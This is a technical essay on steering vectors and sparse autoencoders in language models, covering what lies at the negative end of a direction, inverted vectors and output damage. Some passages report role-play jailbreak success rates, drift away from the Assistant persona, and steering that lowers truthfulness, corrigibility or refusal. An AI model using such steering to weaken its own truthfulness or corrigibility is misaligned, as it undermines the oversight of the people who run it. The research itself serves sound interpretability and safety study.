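### Moving away from the Assistant

Some directions have one specific character at one end and a mix of many characters at the other. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates a chat model's usual character, the helpful Assistant, from other characters it can play. They had three models play 275 roles, from lawyers to ghosts, and answer 240 questions in each role. The axis is a model's mean activation as the Assistant minus its mean activation across all the roles it fully adopted.

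Its negative end is therefore an average of hundreds of characters, including hermits, pilgrims, ghosts and whales, much as the reverse of "mammal" in the earlier example was an even mixture of bird, fish and reptile. It isn't obvious what a model should become when it moves towards all these characters at once.

Lu and colleagues tested this with 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as researcher and debugger. Models usually accept these roles but still identify themselves as an AI. The researchers steered the models away from the Assistant and asked them questions such as "Who are you?"

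| Model | Characters that appeared | With extreme steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | About as many human as nonhuman | Mystical, theatrical prose |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mostly nonhuman | Mystical, theatrical prose |
| Qwen 3 32B | Mostly human | Often still human, with an invented past |

Qwen, playing an economist, normally named the company that developed it when asked where it came from. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. With stronger steering, the debugger was called C-17 and prayed to "the god of the code".

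Subtracting the vector makes the model stop being the Assistant and become another character, though the vector doesn't fully determine which one. None of these characters is the opposite of a helpful assistant, as a saboteur might be, and each has plenty of content of its own, so "absence" doesn't describe the result well either. The mystical style may predate chat training. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to versions of Gemma and Llama that had no chat training, the models wrote more about helping people as therapists or consultants and less about spiritual or religious purposes, so subtracting it might do the reverse.

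Although developers train the Assistant to be harmless, the far end may not represent harmfulness. Lu and colleagues used prompts that ask a model to play a character who would help with harmful requests. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful answers much less common, while steering away made them only slightly more common. These prompts already succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, however, so the limited room for an increase may have hidden part of the effect of steering away.

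But they also found that the particular character matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, yet Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Across all the roles, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Moving away from the Assistant therefore allows the model to adopt a harmful character but doesn't ensure that it will.

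For keeping a model in character, Lu and colleagues used a method that avoids pushing every activation by the same amount. If v is the Assistant axis scaled to length 1 and τ is a chosen minimum, the method replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

The formula raises the component h·v to τ when it is below τ, and otherwise changes nothing because the second term is zero. Lu and colleagues chose a τ close to the Assistant's usual value and applied the limit at several layers. This cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability.

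## Can the two ends of one direction carry unrelated concepts?

A network can store two unrelated concepts at opposite ends of one direction, so that subtracting one produces the other. The clearest demonstrations come from very small artificial networks. In language models, researchers have found many directions with a concept at each end, but the two concepts are rarely opposites.

### Two features on one line

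A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a topic or a tone. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose that x₁ measures how much a text is about weddings and x₂ measures how much of it is computer code, and that neither can be negative. The network stores both in a single number,

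h = x₁ − x₂.

The model reads the amounts of weddings and code back from h using ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU(h) gives the amount of weddings, and ReLU(−h) gives the amount of code.

| Weddings, x₁ | Code, x₂ | Stored number, h | Weddings read back | Code read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
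| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network recovers the features of the first three texts correctly. In the last one, the two features partly cancel out, so the network underestimates the wedding feature and fails to detect the code feature. Such errors are rare if the features seldom occur together. If each appears in 5% of texts, independently of the other, both appear in only one text in 400.

Suppose we steer the network while it processes the first text, where h is 3. Subtracting 3 gives 0, which represents neither weddings nor code. Subtracting 6 gives −3, which represents 3 units of code. Subtracting more than 3 therefore introduces code instead of only reducing weddings. Ablation would set h to 0, which removes weddings without introducing code.

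Two features stored like this form an antipodal pair. Negating one feature's direction gives the other's, whatever the two features mean.

### Which features share a line

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. The result depended on how often each feature was absent.

| How often the features occurred | What the network stored |
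|---|---|
| Densely | The two most important features, at right angles |
| Absent 80% of the time | The four most important, as two antipodal pairs |
| Absent 90% of the time | All five, arranged as a pentagon |

When five features' directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, the reverse of one points midway between two others, 36° from each. If all five directions have the same length, reversing one feature activates each of those two at 81% of full strength, before any filtering. The opposite end of a direction can therefore also represent a mixture of other features.

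The mixture can be spread across many more features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) stored 160 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was absent 99% of the time and overlapped slightly with very many others. A reversed direction in such a network would not correspond to any single feature.

None of these arrangements depends on what the features mean. Putting two features at opposite ends of a line causes errors only when both are present, so the best pairs are features that seldom occur together. Some opposites fit this description, such as singular and plural for a single noun, but so do many unrelated pairs, such as weddings and computer code. Other opposites often occur together. A film review may praise the acting and criticise the plot, so positive and negative opinions would be a poor pair to put on one line if the network had to track both.

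It isn't clear how far this applies to language models. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so many features may have no other feature pointing the opposite way. Reversing the direction of such a feature need not produce a direction that means anything in particular.

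### Latents that work at only one end

To find out what lies at each end of a language model's directions, researchers often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the networks that rebuild an activation from a few active latents. An SAE approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and zᵢ is that latent's value. Most of the values are zero for any given activation. In a standard SAE the rest are positive, so each latent has a meaning at one end only. To describe the line shared by weddings and code, such an SAE needs two latents that point in opposite directions.

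Bal's experiments show that using one latent for both ends of a direction can go wrong, because the two ends can represent unrelated features. Bal trained a small network with only 8 dimensions on 32 features, 22 of which it learned to represent well, and then trained a standard SAE with 128 latents on the network's activations. The features were random numbers drawn independently, so no two of them could be opposites in meaning. Yet the network stored features 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.9998, and did the same with features 0 and 5.

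Researchers commonly count a feature as recovered if some latent's direction lines up with it closely enough, whether or not the direction is reversed. By this measure, the SAE recovered all 22 features. But two of the matches were backwards:

| Feature | Best-matching latent | Match, ignoring the sign | Inputs with the feature on which the latent fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78, reversed | 0.9997 | 0% |
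| 5 | 22, reversed | 0.9998 | 0% |

Latent 78 fired on every input that contained feature 1, and latent 22 fired on every input that contained feature 0. Bal calls features 8 and 5 "causally inert" because ablating the latents supposed to represent them had no effect, but those latents were already at zero when the features were present.

Steering gave a different result. Bal took inputs without the missing feature and forced the latent to a negative value, which subtracts its direction. In five antipodal pairs, this raised the missing feature 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other features on average. Latent 78 therefore detects feature 1 when it fires and produces feature 8 when its direction is subtracted, although the two features are unrelated.

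Antipodal pairs don't explain every inert feature. Bal also audited a deliberately worse SAE, which allowed 13 active latents at a time instead of 4. One of its features had a match of only 0.924 and no antipodal partner. Its latent was so close to the cut-off for becoming active that the count of inert features differed between the Windows and Linux versions of the same software. When the latent failed to activate, it was because other latents ranked above it, not because it pointed the wrong way.

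An audit of a published SAE for GPT-2 small recovered only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the seven was inert. That is too few to estimate how common the problem is.

### Allowing negative values

An SAE could represent both ends of a line with one latent, instead of two, if its latents could take negative values. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that the usual restriction to non-negative values splits natural axes such as male and female into separate latents, or loses one side altogether. Their SAE keeps the k values furthest from zero, whatever their sign. If the candidate values are 3, −5, 1 and −0.5, and k is 2, a standard TopK SAE keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5.

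Zhu and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", and they show one latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". A signed latent can therefore have contrasting ends, but they chose this one to illustrate a contrast, so we can't infer from it what the others look like.

Zhu and colleagues ran broader tests on four language models. AbsTopK rebuilt activations more accurately than two kinds of unsigned SAE at most settings, and it did better on most of the benchmarks. They emphasized a test called spurious correlation removal, which starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so the classifier can use gender to guess the profession. They then switched off selected latents and measured how much of the possible improvement in accuracy this achieved. AbsTopK scored highest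 in all eight combinations of model and layer. At one layer of Qwen3-4B, for example, it scored 0.35 and TopK scored 0.26.

This test sets latents to zero, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as a test of steering in both directions. Setting latents to zero is ablation, which doesn't depend on a direction's sign. A good score shows that the latents separate gender from profession, but not what a latent's negative end means or what subtracting its direction would do.

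The advantage also didn't hold up in a second comparison. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) adopted signed latents as one step towards SAEs that learn the same latents each time they're trained on the same data. Their results for Pythia-160M, a small language model, were mixed.

| Measure | TopK (unsigned) | AbsTopK (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in rebuilding activations (lower is better) | 0.166 | 0.177 |
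| Similarity of latent directions between training runs | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| Overlap in which latents were active between runs | 0.398 | 0.631 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.381 | 0.330 |

Signed latents were more consistent between runs but rebuilt activations less accurately, and the same happened with a vision model. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues. On artificial data, signed latents reduced the error, from 0.447 to 0.318 in one case, but the features in those data could themselves be positive or negative. Activations from real models may contain fewer such features.

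Nelson and colleagues also offer a reason for the lower score on spurious correlations. In an unsigned SAE, zero clearly means that the concept is absent, but in a signed SAE, zero lies between two concepts, so removing a latent's contribution removes whichever one was present.

The sign of a latent also has no fixed meaning. Flipping both the latent's direction and its value leaves the reconstructed activation unchanged, so Nelson and colleagues treat two SAEs as equivalent if they differ only in this way. The same latent could therefore be positive for "man" after one training run and positive for "woman" after another.

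### Are the two ends opposites?

In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the two ends of signed latents have opposite meanings. They had designed a signed SAE for contrasts such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". Each latent is zero when the activation's component along its direction is small, and becomes positive or negative when the component passes a threshold on either side.

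The signed design saved space. Wieciech and colleagues compared a signed SAE with 16,384 latents to an unsigned one with 32,768, at three places in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With about 64 latents active per token, the signed SAE explained nearly as much of the variation in the activations as the unsigned one, or slightly more. Its share of unused latents was also 35 to 82 percentage points lower. Between 8% and 77% of its latents had enough activity on both the positive and negative sides to measure, depending on the place and the model.

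A signed SAE can use one latent for two features that point in opposite directions, whether their meanings are opposite, like high and low pressure, or unrelated, like weddings and code. If half of all features come in such antipodal pairs, a signed SAE needs three latents for every four that an unsigned one needs.

Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 latents that were active on both sides and collected 12 passages for each end. They gave the passages to two language model judges without saying which end was positive. The judges described each end, then classified the pair as opposites, the same subject without opposition, unrelated, or unclear.

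Wieciech and colleagues could establish a consensus on 135 latents. Only two of these (1.5%) had opposite ends, and 64% had unrelated ends. When they paired ends from different latents at random, the judges called 65% of the pairs unrelated, so the two ends of a real latent were no more closely related than two ends picked by chance. The figure for AbsTopK was only slightly lower, at 59%. It was 63% for pairs of nearly opposite latents from an unsigned SAE, which suggests that the result isn't peculiar to signed SAEs.

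One of the rare latents with related ends had plural nouns for concrete, countable things at one end and abstract plural nouns at the other. A latent from a separate list is more typical, with the phrase "Parent Revolution" at one end and words connected with media owned by Rupert Murdoch at the other.

The audit probably missed some relations. When the judges compared passages from the same end of a latent, they recognised a connection only 75% of the time, though there were just 12 such cases. They agreed with each other only moderately. Both judges could at least partly interpret both ends of only 36% of the latents, and two ends that nobody can describe may still be opposed in some way that affects the model's output. But both judges identified all four clear opposites that the researchers had included as a check, so if opposites were common among these latents, the audit should have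 found more than two. The models were small, however, and larger ones may organise their features differently.

Wieciech and colleagues conclude that they should have expected the two ends of a latent to carry concepts that are usually unrelated. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations with few active latents, which favours putting features that seldom occur together on the same latent. Such features only occasionally form a contrast that a person would recognise.

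### Mirror-image effects without opposite meanings

The same latents behaved much more symmetrically when Wieciech and colleagues used them for steering. They set each latent to a high positive value and then to a strongly negative one, both within its normal range, and recorded how each change affected the probability of every next token. Their score is 1 if the two changes shift every token's probability in opposite directions by proportional amounts, and −1 if both changes have the same effect.

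| What the researchers pushed both ways | Average score, by place and model |
|---|---|
| Latents from their signed SAE | 0.52 to 0.97 |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random directions | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| Pairs of unsigned latents with nearly opposite directions | −0.71 to −0.38 |

Steering along a signed latent in its positive and negative directions had largely opposite effects on the predictions, even though the concepts at its two ends were usually unrelated. Steering either way along a random direction disturbed the predictions in much the same way.

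These findings are compatible because the two ends of a direction can have mirrored effects without representing opposite concepts. On the line shared by weddings and code, moving towards weddings makes "bride" more likely and "function" less likely, and moving towards code does the reverse, even though code is not the opposite of weddings. For a vector added after the last layer, the earlier formula for log-odds guarantees this symmetry whatever the vector represents. So when subtracting a vector reverses the effects of adding it, this shows that the model uses the direction consistently. Finding out whether the far end is the concept's opposite requires checking which words become more likely there.

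The mirror image also applies only within the range of values that the latents normally take. A larger push could simply damage the text.

The result for pairs of unsigned latents is harder to explain. The effects overlapped when two latents with nearly opposite directions were driven in opposition. If the latents were two ends of one axis, this should have worked as well as moving one signed latent back and forth. Two latents with nearly opposite directions are therefore not necessarily a concept and its opposite, or even two ends of an axis that the model uses as one.

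### Many features at each end

A steering vector made from example texts usually combines many features, so its opposite end can be more varied than a single latent's. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) build such vectors out of SAE latents, so the features on each side can be listed. They take a difference of means between latent values instead of the usual raw activations. If the goal is anger, latents more active in the angry texts get a positive number, and those more active in the comparison texts get a negative one. They discard latents that respond mainly to the start of a text and latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens, which tend to be too general. From the remainder, they keep a chosen number of the most positive latents and of the most negative, then calculate a steering vector that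 should raise the positive group and lower the negative group.

Reversing this vector should raise the negative latents. As with any difference-of-means vector, these depend on the comparison texts. If those texts have nothing in common except that they aren't angry, the negative latents will probably be more varied than the positive ones, since the angry texts share their anger.

Soo and colleagues tested their vectors on nine goals, including anger, love, French, London and weddings. They scored the steered text from 0 to 1 by multiplying its ratings for behaviour and coherence. On Gemma-2-2B, their method averaged 0.47, compared with 0.22 for ordinary difference-of-means vectors. On Gemma-2-9B, the averages were 0.40 and 0.27. These scores measure steering towards the goal, so they don't show what the reversed vectors would produce.

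## Can a direction detect a concept and yet suppress it when added?

A direction can detect a concept almost perfectly and still suppress it when added, in which case subtracting the direction promotes the concept. This can happen because a direction only has to correlate with the concept in a model's activations to detect it, but the effect of adding the direction depends on how later layers use it. Similarly, a hot radiator is good evidence of cold weather, but turning it up makes the room warmer.

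### Detecting and promoting

Let d be the difference-of-means vector for a concept. Let g describe how the model's output responds to small changes at this layer, so that adding a small vector w changes the concept's expression by w·g. Then

w detects the concept if w·d > 0, and

adding w promotes the concept if w·g > 0.

The two conditions involve different vectors, so one can hold without the other. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with d = (2, 1) and g = (−1, 3).

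| Direction, w | Detection, w·d | Effect of adding, w·g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |

All three directions give higher scores to texts with the concept, but adding (1, 0) suppresses the concept because it raises only the first number, which works against the concept. In ordinary texts, the first number also rises when the concept is present, but the second number's effect outweighs the first's. The two numbers could stand for two attention heads, one of which counteracts the other. Cheng and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 2B, where one head worked against the refusal vector.

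A direction that detects a concept may also do little to promote or suppress it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied whether Gemma takes different risks after gains and losses that have been realised (settled rather than still on paper). A direction at layer 18 detected whether gains and losses were realised, even in prompts unlike those used to build it, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's choices.

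Galeone and Ettorre (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that the same direction worked for both detection and control in one case but not in another. In the first, a single direction both detected and changed whether a model wrote clean JSON or wrapped it in Markdown. In the second, a direction separated real entities from invented ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, but it was nearly perpendicular (about 83°) to the direction that made the model refuse.

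Steering can also work when decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming an object's colour. Across six models and twelve tasks, it found ten cases in which the vector worked but the logit lens, which translates activations into vocabulary words, couldn't recover the answer. A more powerful nonlinear probe recovered it in five of them, so the answer was present in some form in those five and may have been in the others.

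### Inverted vectors in attention heads

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy searched for vectors that detect a concept but reverse it when added. For each attention head, they computed a difference-of-means vector from the head's outputs, then added multiples of it to the head's output. An inverted steering vector had to meet three conditions over the range of coefficients that left the model's output intact.

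| Condition | How they measured it | Requirement in the main search |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminability | AUROC of the vector as a detector | At least 0.85, or 0.8 for truthfulness |
| Effect size | Highest average concept score with a negative coefficient, minus the lowest with a positive one | Among the three largest |
| Monotonicity | Rank correlation between the coefficient and the average concept score | −0.5 or lower |

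Regular steering vectors had to meet the same conditions with the signs reversed, so that positive coefficients raised the score.

The monotonicity condition is necessary because the effect size can't be negative. Both ranges of coefficients include zero, so the highest score in one is at least as high as the lowest score in the other. For the same reason, a large effect size doesn't show that steering works with both signs. If the unsteered score is 0.5, and subtracting the direction raises it to 0.9 while adding the direction leaves it unchanged, the effect size is still 0.4.

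Torop and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts: wealth-seeking, refusal, truthfulness, corrigibility (accepting correction) and myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). Their main search used multiple-choice questions. For each model and concept, they steered every sufficiently discriminative head with more than 40 coefficients between −200 and 200. They discarded coefficients that produced more invalid answers or made the model choose the same option over 80% of the time.

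They then retested the three strongest inverted vectors and the three strongest regular ones from each of the 15 combinations on new questions, 45 of each in total. One inverted vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, an effect size of 0.5 and a rank correlation of −1, meaning that each increase in the coefficient, from the most negative to the most positive, lowered the model's average wealth-seeking score.

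This shows that inverted vectors exist, but not how common they are, because the equal numbers of inverted and regular vectors come from the selection procedure. Because the multiple-choice questions have only two answers, they also can't show whether adding an inverted vector removes a concept or produces its opposite. The researchers also found examples in open-ended text, but they selected four of these as illustrations.

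The results may not apply to vectors in the residual stream, where most of the refusal and persona experiments took place. Every head adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector computed there combines the outputs of many heads, and the regular heads may outweigh the inverted ones. In the two-number example, the first component is inverted, but adding the full difference (2, 1) still promotes the concept.

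### Following the effect into later heads

Torop and colleagues measured how steering one head affects the heads in later layers, because testing the sign of every head by generating text would be slow. Each later head has its own difference-of-means vector, which gives a concept score for its output. The early head's vector is probably regular if steering that head towards the concept raises the later scores, and probably inverted if it lowers them.

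For each coefficient, they calculated

response = average change in the later head's score / standard deviation of that score across unsteered questions.

Suppose a later head's score normally has a standard deviation of 2. If steering with a coefficient of 5 lowers the score by 1 on average, the response is −0.5 standard deviations. If a coefficient of −5 raises it by 1, the response is +0.5, so the slope is −0.1 per unit of steering. The researchers averaged these slopes over all the later heads that detected the concept well. They call the average the "spoof score" because steering imitates the presence of the concept in the first head.

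The spoof score separated the 45 inverted vectors from the 45 regular ones with an AUROC of 0.91. The sign of the score classified 81% of the vectors correctly. Among the 36 vectors with the strongest and most consistent effects, the AUROC rose to 0.99.

They measured these responses at the last token of the question, so the reversal must begin before the model starts writing its answer. The test is also faster than generating answers. For one coefficient for corrigibility in Gemma, it took 3 seconds instead of nearly 3 minutes.

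However, the test doesn't explain why the vectors are inverted, and Torop and colleagues treat the later heads' responses as a symptom rather than a cause. The result also depends on which later heads are averaged. Some of them could be inverted themselves, and a higher score in those heads would not mean that the model is about to express the concept more. Averaging over many heads should help if most are regular.

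### Correcting Inference-Time Intervention

Inverted vectors are a practical problem for Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a steering method from 2023. ITI ranks attention heads by how well they detect a concept, then steers the best ones together, using positive coefficients to promote the concept and negative ones to suppress it. If some of these heads have inverted vectors, steering them counteracts the effect of steering the rest.

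Torop and colleagues changed one step by calculating each selected head's spoof score before steering and flipping the sign of its vector if the score was negative. They compared the original and corrected versions at promoting and suppressing the five concepts in the three models, using a language model to judge open-ended answers. The corrected version did better in 27 of the 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen.

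The table shows the results for truthfulness in Gemma, where the score runs from 0 to 1.

| Goal | Unsteered | Ordinary ITI | ITI with flipped signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise truthfulness | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Lower truthfulness | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Ordinary ITI had no effect when used to raise truthfulness. When it was used to lower truthfulness, the score rose slightly, though by little enough to be due to chance. With the signs flipped, steering worked in both directions.

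A search on a separate set of questions determined the number of heads and the coefficient for each version. For raising truthfulness, the selected coefficient was 0.25 for ordinary ITI, the smallest available, and 8 for the corrected version. This is consistent with the idea that ordinary ITI had little to gain from stronger steering because some of its heads counteracted others. But the search allowed only positive coefficients for promotion and only negative ones for suppression, so ordinary ITI could not reverse all its heads at once. Doing so might have achieved part of the corrected version's improvement.

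The gains suggest that inverted vectors are not extremely rare among the heads ITI would select, since flipping signs probably wouldn't help so often if nearly all the vectors were regular. But the gains don't give a reliable count of inverted vectors, because the spoof score sometimes flags the wrong heads.

### Inputs that respond in reverse

An inverted vector has the wrong effect on average, but even a vector with the right average effect can have the wrong effect on particular inputs. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat had the reverse of the intended effect on many inputs, partly because the models favoured certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Mostly the same behaviours were hard to steer in both models.

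*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigated why steering sometimes fails, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. One question in the myopia dataset offers $10 now (the myopic answer) or $100 in a week. Braun recorded the residual stream once with the myopic answer filled in and once with the other answer, then subtracted the second activation from the first. The steering vector for myopia was the average of 250 such differences.

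Braun added each vector while the model answered 500 new questions. On about a third of the questions overall, adding the vector made the answer showing the behaviour less likely relative to the other answer. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Reversed responses were more common when the training differences pointed in inconsistent directions. For example, suppose the differences for five questions lie along one line, with values of 3, 3, 3, −2 and −2. The steering vector is their average, 1. Adding it moves three activations towards the myopic answer and two away from it. Subtracting it does the reverse, so neither sign works for all five questions. Flipping an inverted vector improves the average result, but flipping this one would only change which inputs respond correctly.

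Braun measured consistency by taking the cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. Datasets with higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer reversed responses. The same was true of datasets where the activations for the two answers were further apart along the steering vector, relative to their spread.

Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with added instructions or examples of the behaviour. These additions made the differences more consistent, but no kind of prompt clearly steered better than the others, and steering reversed between 29% and 43% of responses with every kind. Consistent differences may therefore be a sign that a behaviour is easy to steer rather than the cause.

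Inconsistent differences also don't explain inverted vectors very well. Braun found the most reversals where a vector separated the two kinds of activation poorly, but Torop and colleagues considered only vectors that separated them well. The two problems can still overlap, because an inverted vector is defined by its average effect and may have the normal effect on some inputs.

### Between the best probe and the best steering vector

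Even when a vector has the expected sign, the direction that detects a concept best is usually not the one that steers it best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole series of directions between a probe and the difference-of-means vector d:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹d, scaled to length 1.

Here Σ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which such texts differ a lot, which makes w a better probe. As λ grows, w approaches the direction of d. The researchers measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension among texts with the same label.

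The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. Adding a direction more strongly usually has a larger effect, so each direction's strength was adjusted until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount.

In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best at λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to d. The vector d had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89, so a mediocre detector can be a good steering vector. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as d. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as d, but this depended on the texts. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering, the best directions for the two tasks still differed in all six combinations, but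 the advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment shrank or disappeared.

A simple approximation accounts for much of this pattern. Suppose that the model's behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along d. A direction w should then steer with a relative strength of

effect of w / effect of d ≈ (a_w / a_d) × cos(w, d),

where a_w and a_d are the strengths at which the two directions cause the same disturbance on unrelated text. At the probe end of the series, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the limit on disturbance allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as for d. The table compares the predictions with the measured effects at λ = τ, where 1 means as strong as d.

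| Model | Truthfulness, predicted / measured | Sentiment, predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.59 / 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.63 / 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 1.00 |

The individual predictions are rough, especially for Gemma, but they follow the shape of the measured curves well. Over the 14 directions in each series, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00.

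This approximation can explain why a good probe steers weakly, but not why it would steer in reverse. For any positive λ, the angle between w and d is less than 90°, so their cosine is positive. If adding d promotes the concept, the formula predicts that adding w will too. Inverted vectors don't contradict the formula, because the difference-of-means vector itself has the wrong effect, which the formula takes as given. The formula also assumes that subtracting a vector has exactly the opposite effect of adding it, so it cannot predict any other difference between the two.

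Cosines are less informative without a series of related directions like this one. Galeone and Ettorre warn against using the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one to judge whether a concept can be steered. Many directions may detect the same concept perfectly, so a controlling direction at a large angle to one of them may be at a smaller angle to another.

### A bad-news vector with the wrong effect

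A vector in the residual stream can also have the wrong effect on average, though the clearest example here is uncertain. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, made separate vectors for good and bad news in three small chat models. Both vectors were unipolar and used the same neutral prompts for comparison. For example, a good-news prompt described acceptance into a PhD programme, the bad-news version described rejection, and the neutral version described only receiving an email about the programme.

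Venkatesh added and subtracted the vectors while the models processed 50 neutral statements, such as one about borrowing a library book. The score was the average log-probability of positive words, such as "congratulations", minus the average for a second list of words meant to be negative.

| Model | Score rose when good news was added | Score fell when good news was subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% of prompts | 70% |
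| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92% | 84% |

The good-news vector therefore worked in both directions. Adding the bad-news vector should have lowered the score, but it strongly raised the score in Llama-3.2-1B and had little effect in the two Qwen models.

This result is hard to interpret because only one of the supposedly negative words used for scoring, "sorry", suits bad news. The others were "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary" and "received". If the bad-news vector made the model respond less matter-of-factly, words like "noted" would become less likely, and the score could rise without the model becoming cheerful. Still, the score fell on 88% of Llama's actual bad-news prompts, so it was at least somewhat sensitive to bad news.

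The choice of layer may also have contributed. Venkatesh copied activations from the emotional prompts into the neutral ones and selected the layer where this changed the score most. Bad-news activations should lower the score. If Venkatesh selected the layer with the most positive change rather than the largest change of either sign, the procedure would have favoured a layer where bad-news activations raised the score, and an inverted vector would be less surprising.

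In Llama-3.2-1B, subtracting the good-news direction lowered the score more effectively than adding the bad-news direction. But given the word list, a lower score may mean only that the model's reply became flat.

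## When does a negative coefficient only damage the output?

A negative coefficient damages the output without introducing the opposite concept when all it does is push activations to where later layers process them badly. Garbled text usually scores lower on the original concept too, so you can't tell damage from reversal by a lower score alone. It helps to compare the effects of both signs of the coefficient, and of random vectors with the same length as the steering vector.

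### Activations that ordinary text doesn't produce

During training, a model's later layers only process activations that earlier layers produce from ordinary text. Steering can move an activation off-distribution, to a region that ordinary text rarely or never reaches, where training did nothing to make the later layers work well. This may be why ablating the refusal vector made the RWKV model write digits and word fragments.

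*Why Steering Works* (2026) treats ordinary activations as lying on or near a surface in activation space and assumes that the model's output becomes less reliable as activations move away from that surface. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which may meet the surface again at a different distance in each direction. The largest coefficient that keeps the output reliable could therefore differ between adding and subtracting the steering vector.

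*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that, for steering to work, the added vector often has to be about as long as the activation, or longer. Damage to the output can also build up over a long response, because each new token depends on the tokens the model has already written.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) links strong steering to repetition and high perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text). Steering makes the likeliest continuations less likely, and the model may then repeat itself. Adding safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by about two thirds, without changing the steering. One safeguard directly penalised repeated tokens, so the drop in repetition is unsurprising, but the results still suggest that some of the damage is avoidable.

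Incoherent answers also tend to be wrong. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered two Llama models and found that the least coherent answers were correct 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for the most coherent. But the correlation between coherence and correctness across individual answers was only about 0.3, so checking coherence alone will miss many cases of lost ability.

### Equal coefficients, unequal changes

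Adding and subtracting the same vector can change an activation's length by different amounts. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a component of 4 along a steering vector of length 1. Steering changes only that component. The rest of the activation, which is at right angles to the vector, keeps its length of √(10² − 4²), or about 9.2.

| Coefficient | New component | New length | Rotation | Component ÷ length |
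|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | None | 0.40 |
| +8 | 12 | 15.1 | 29° | 0.79 |
| −8 | −4 | 10 | 47° | −0.40 |

The rotation matters because most current language models normalise activations. Before a layer processes an activation, it divides the activation by a measure of its length, then multiplies each number by a fixed weight. The layer therefore responds only to the activation's direction. After normalisation, adding the vector raises the component by 0.39, while subtracting it lowers the component by 0.80. If a coefficient of −8 does more damage than +8, this geometry may be the reason, rather than anything about the concept.

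Adding the vector also reduces the share of the activation's length that comes from everything else, such as information about topic and grammar. That share was 0.92 before steering and falls by a third, to 0.61, at +8. At −8 it is still 0.92, and only the component along the vector is reversed. Which change does more harm depends on how well the later layers cope with each.

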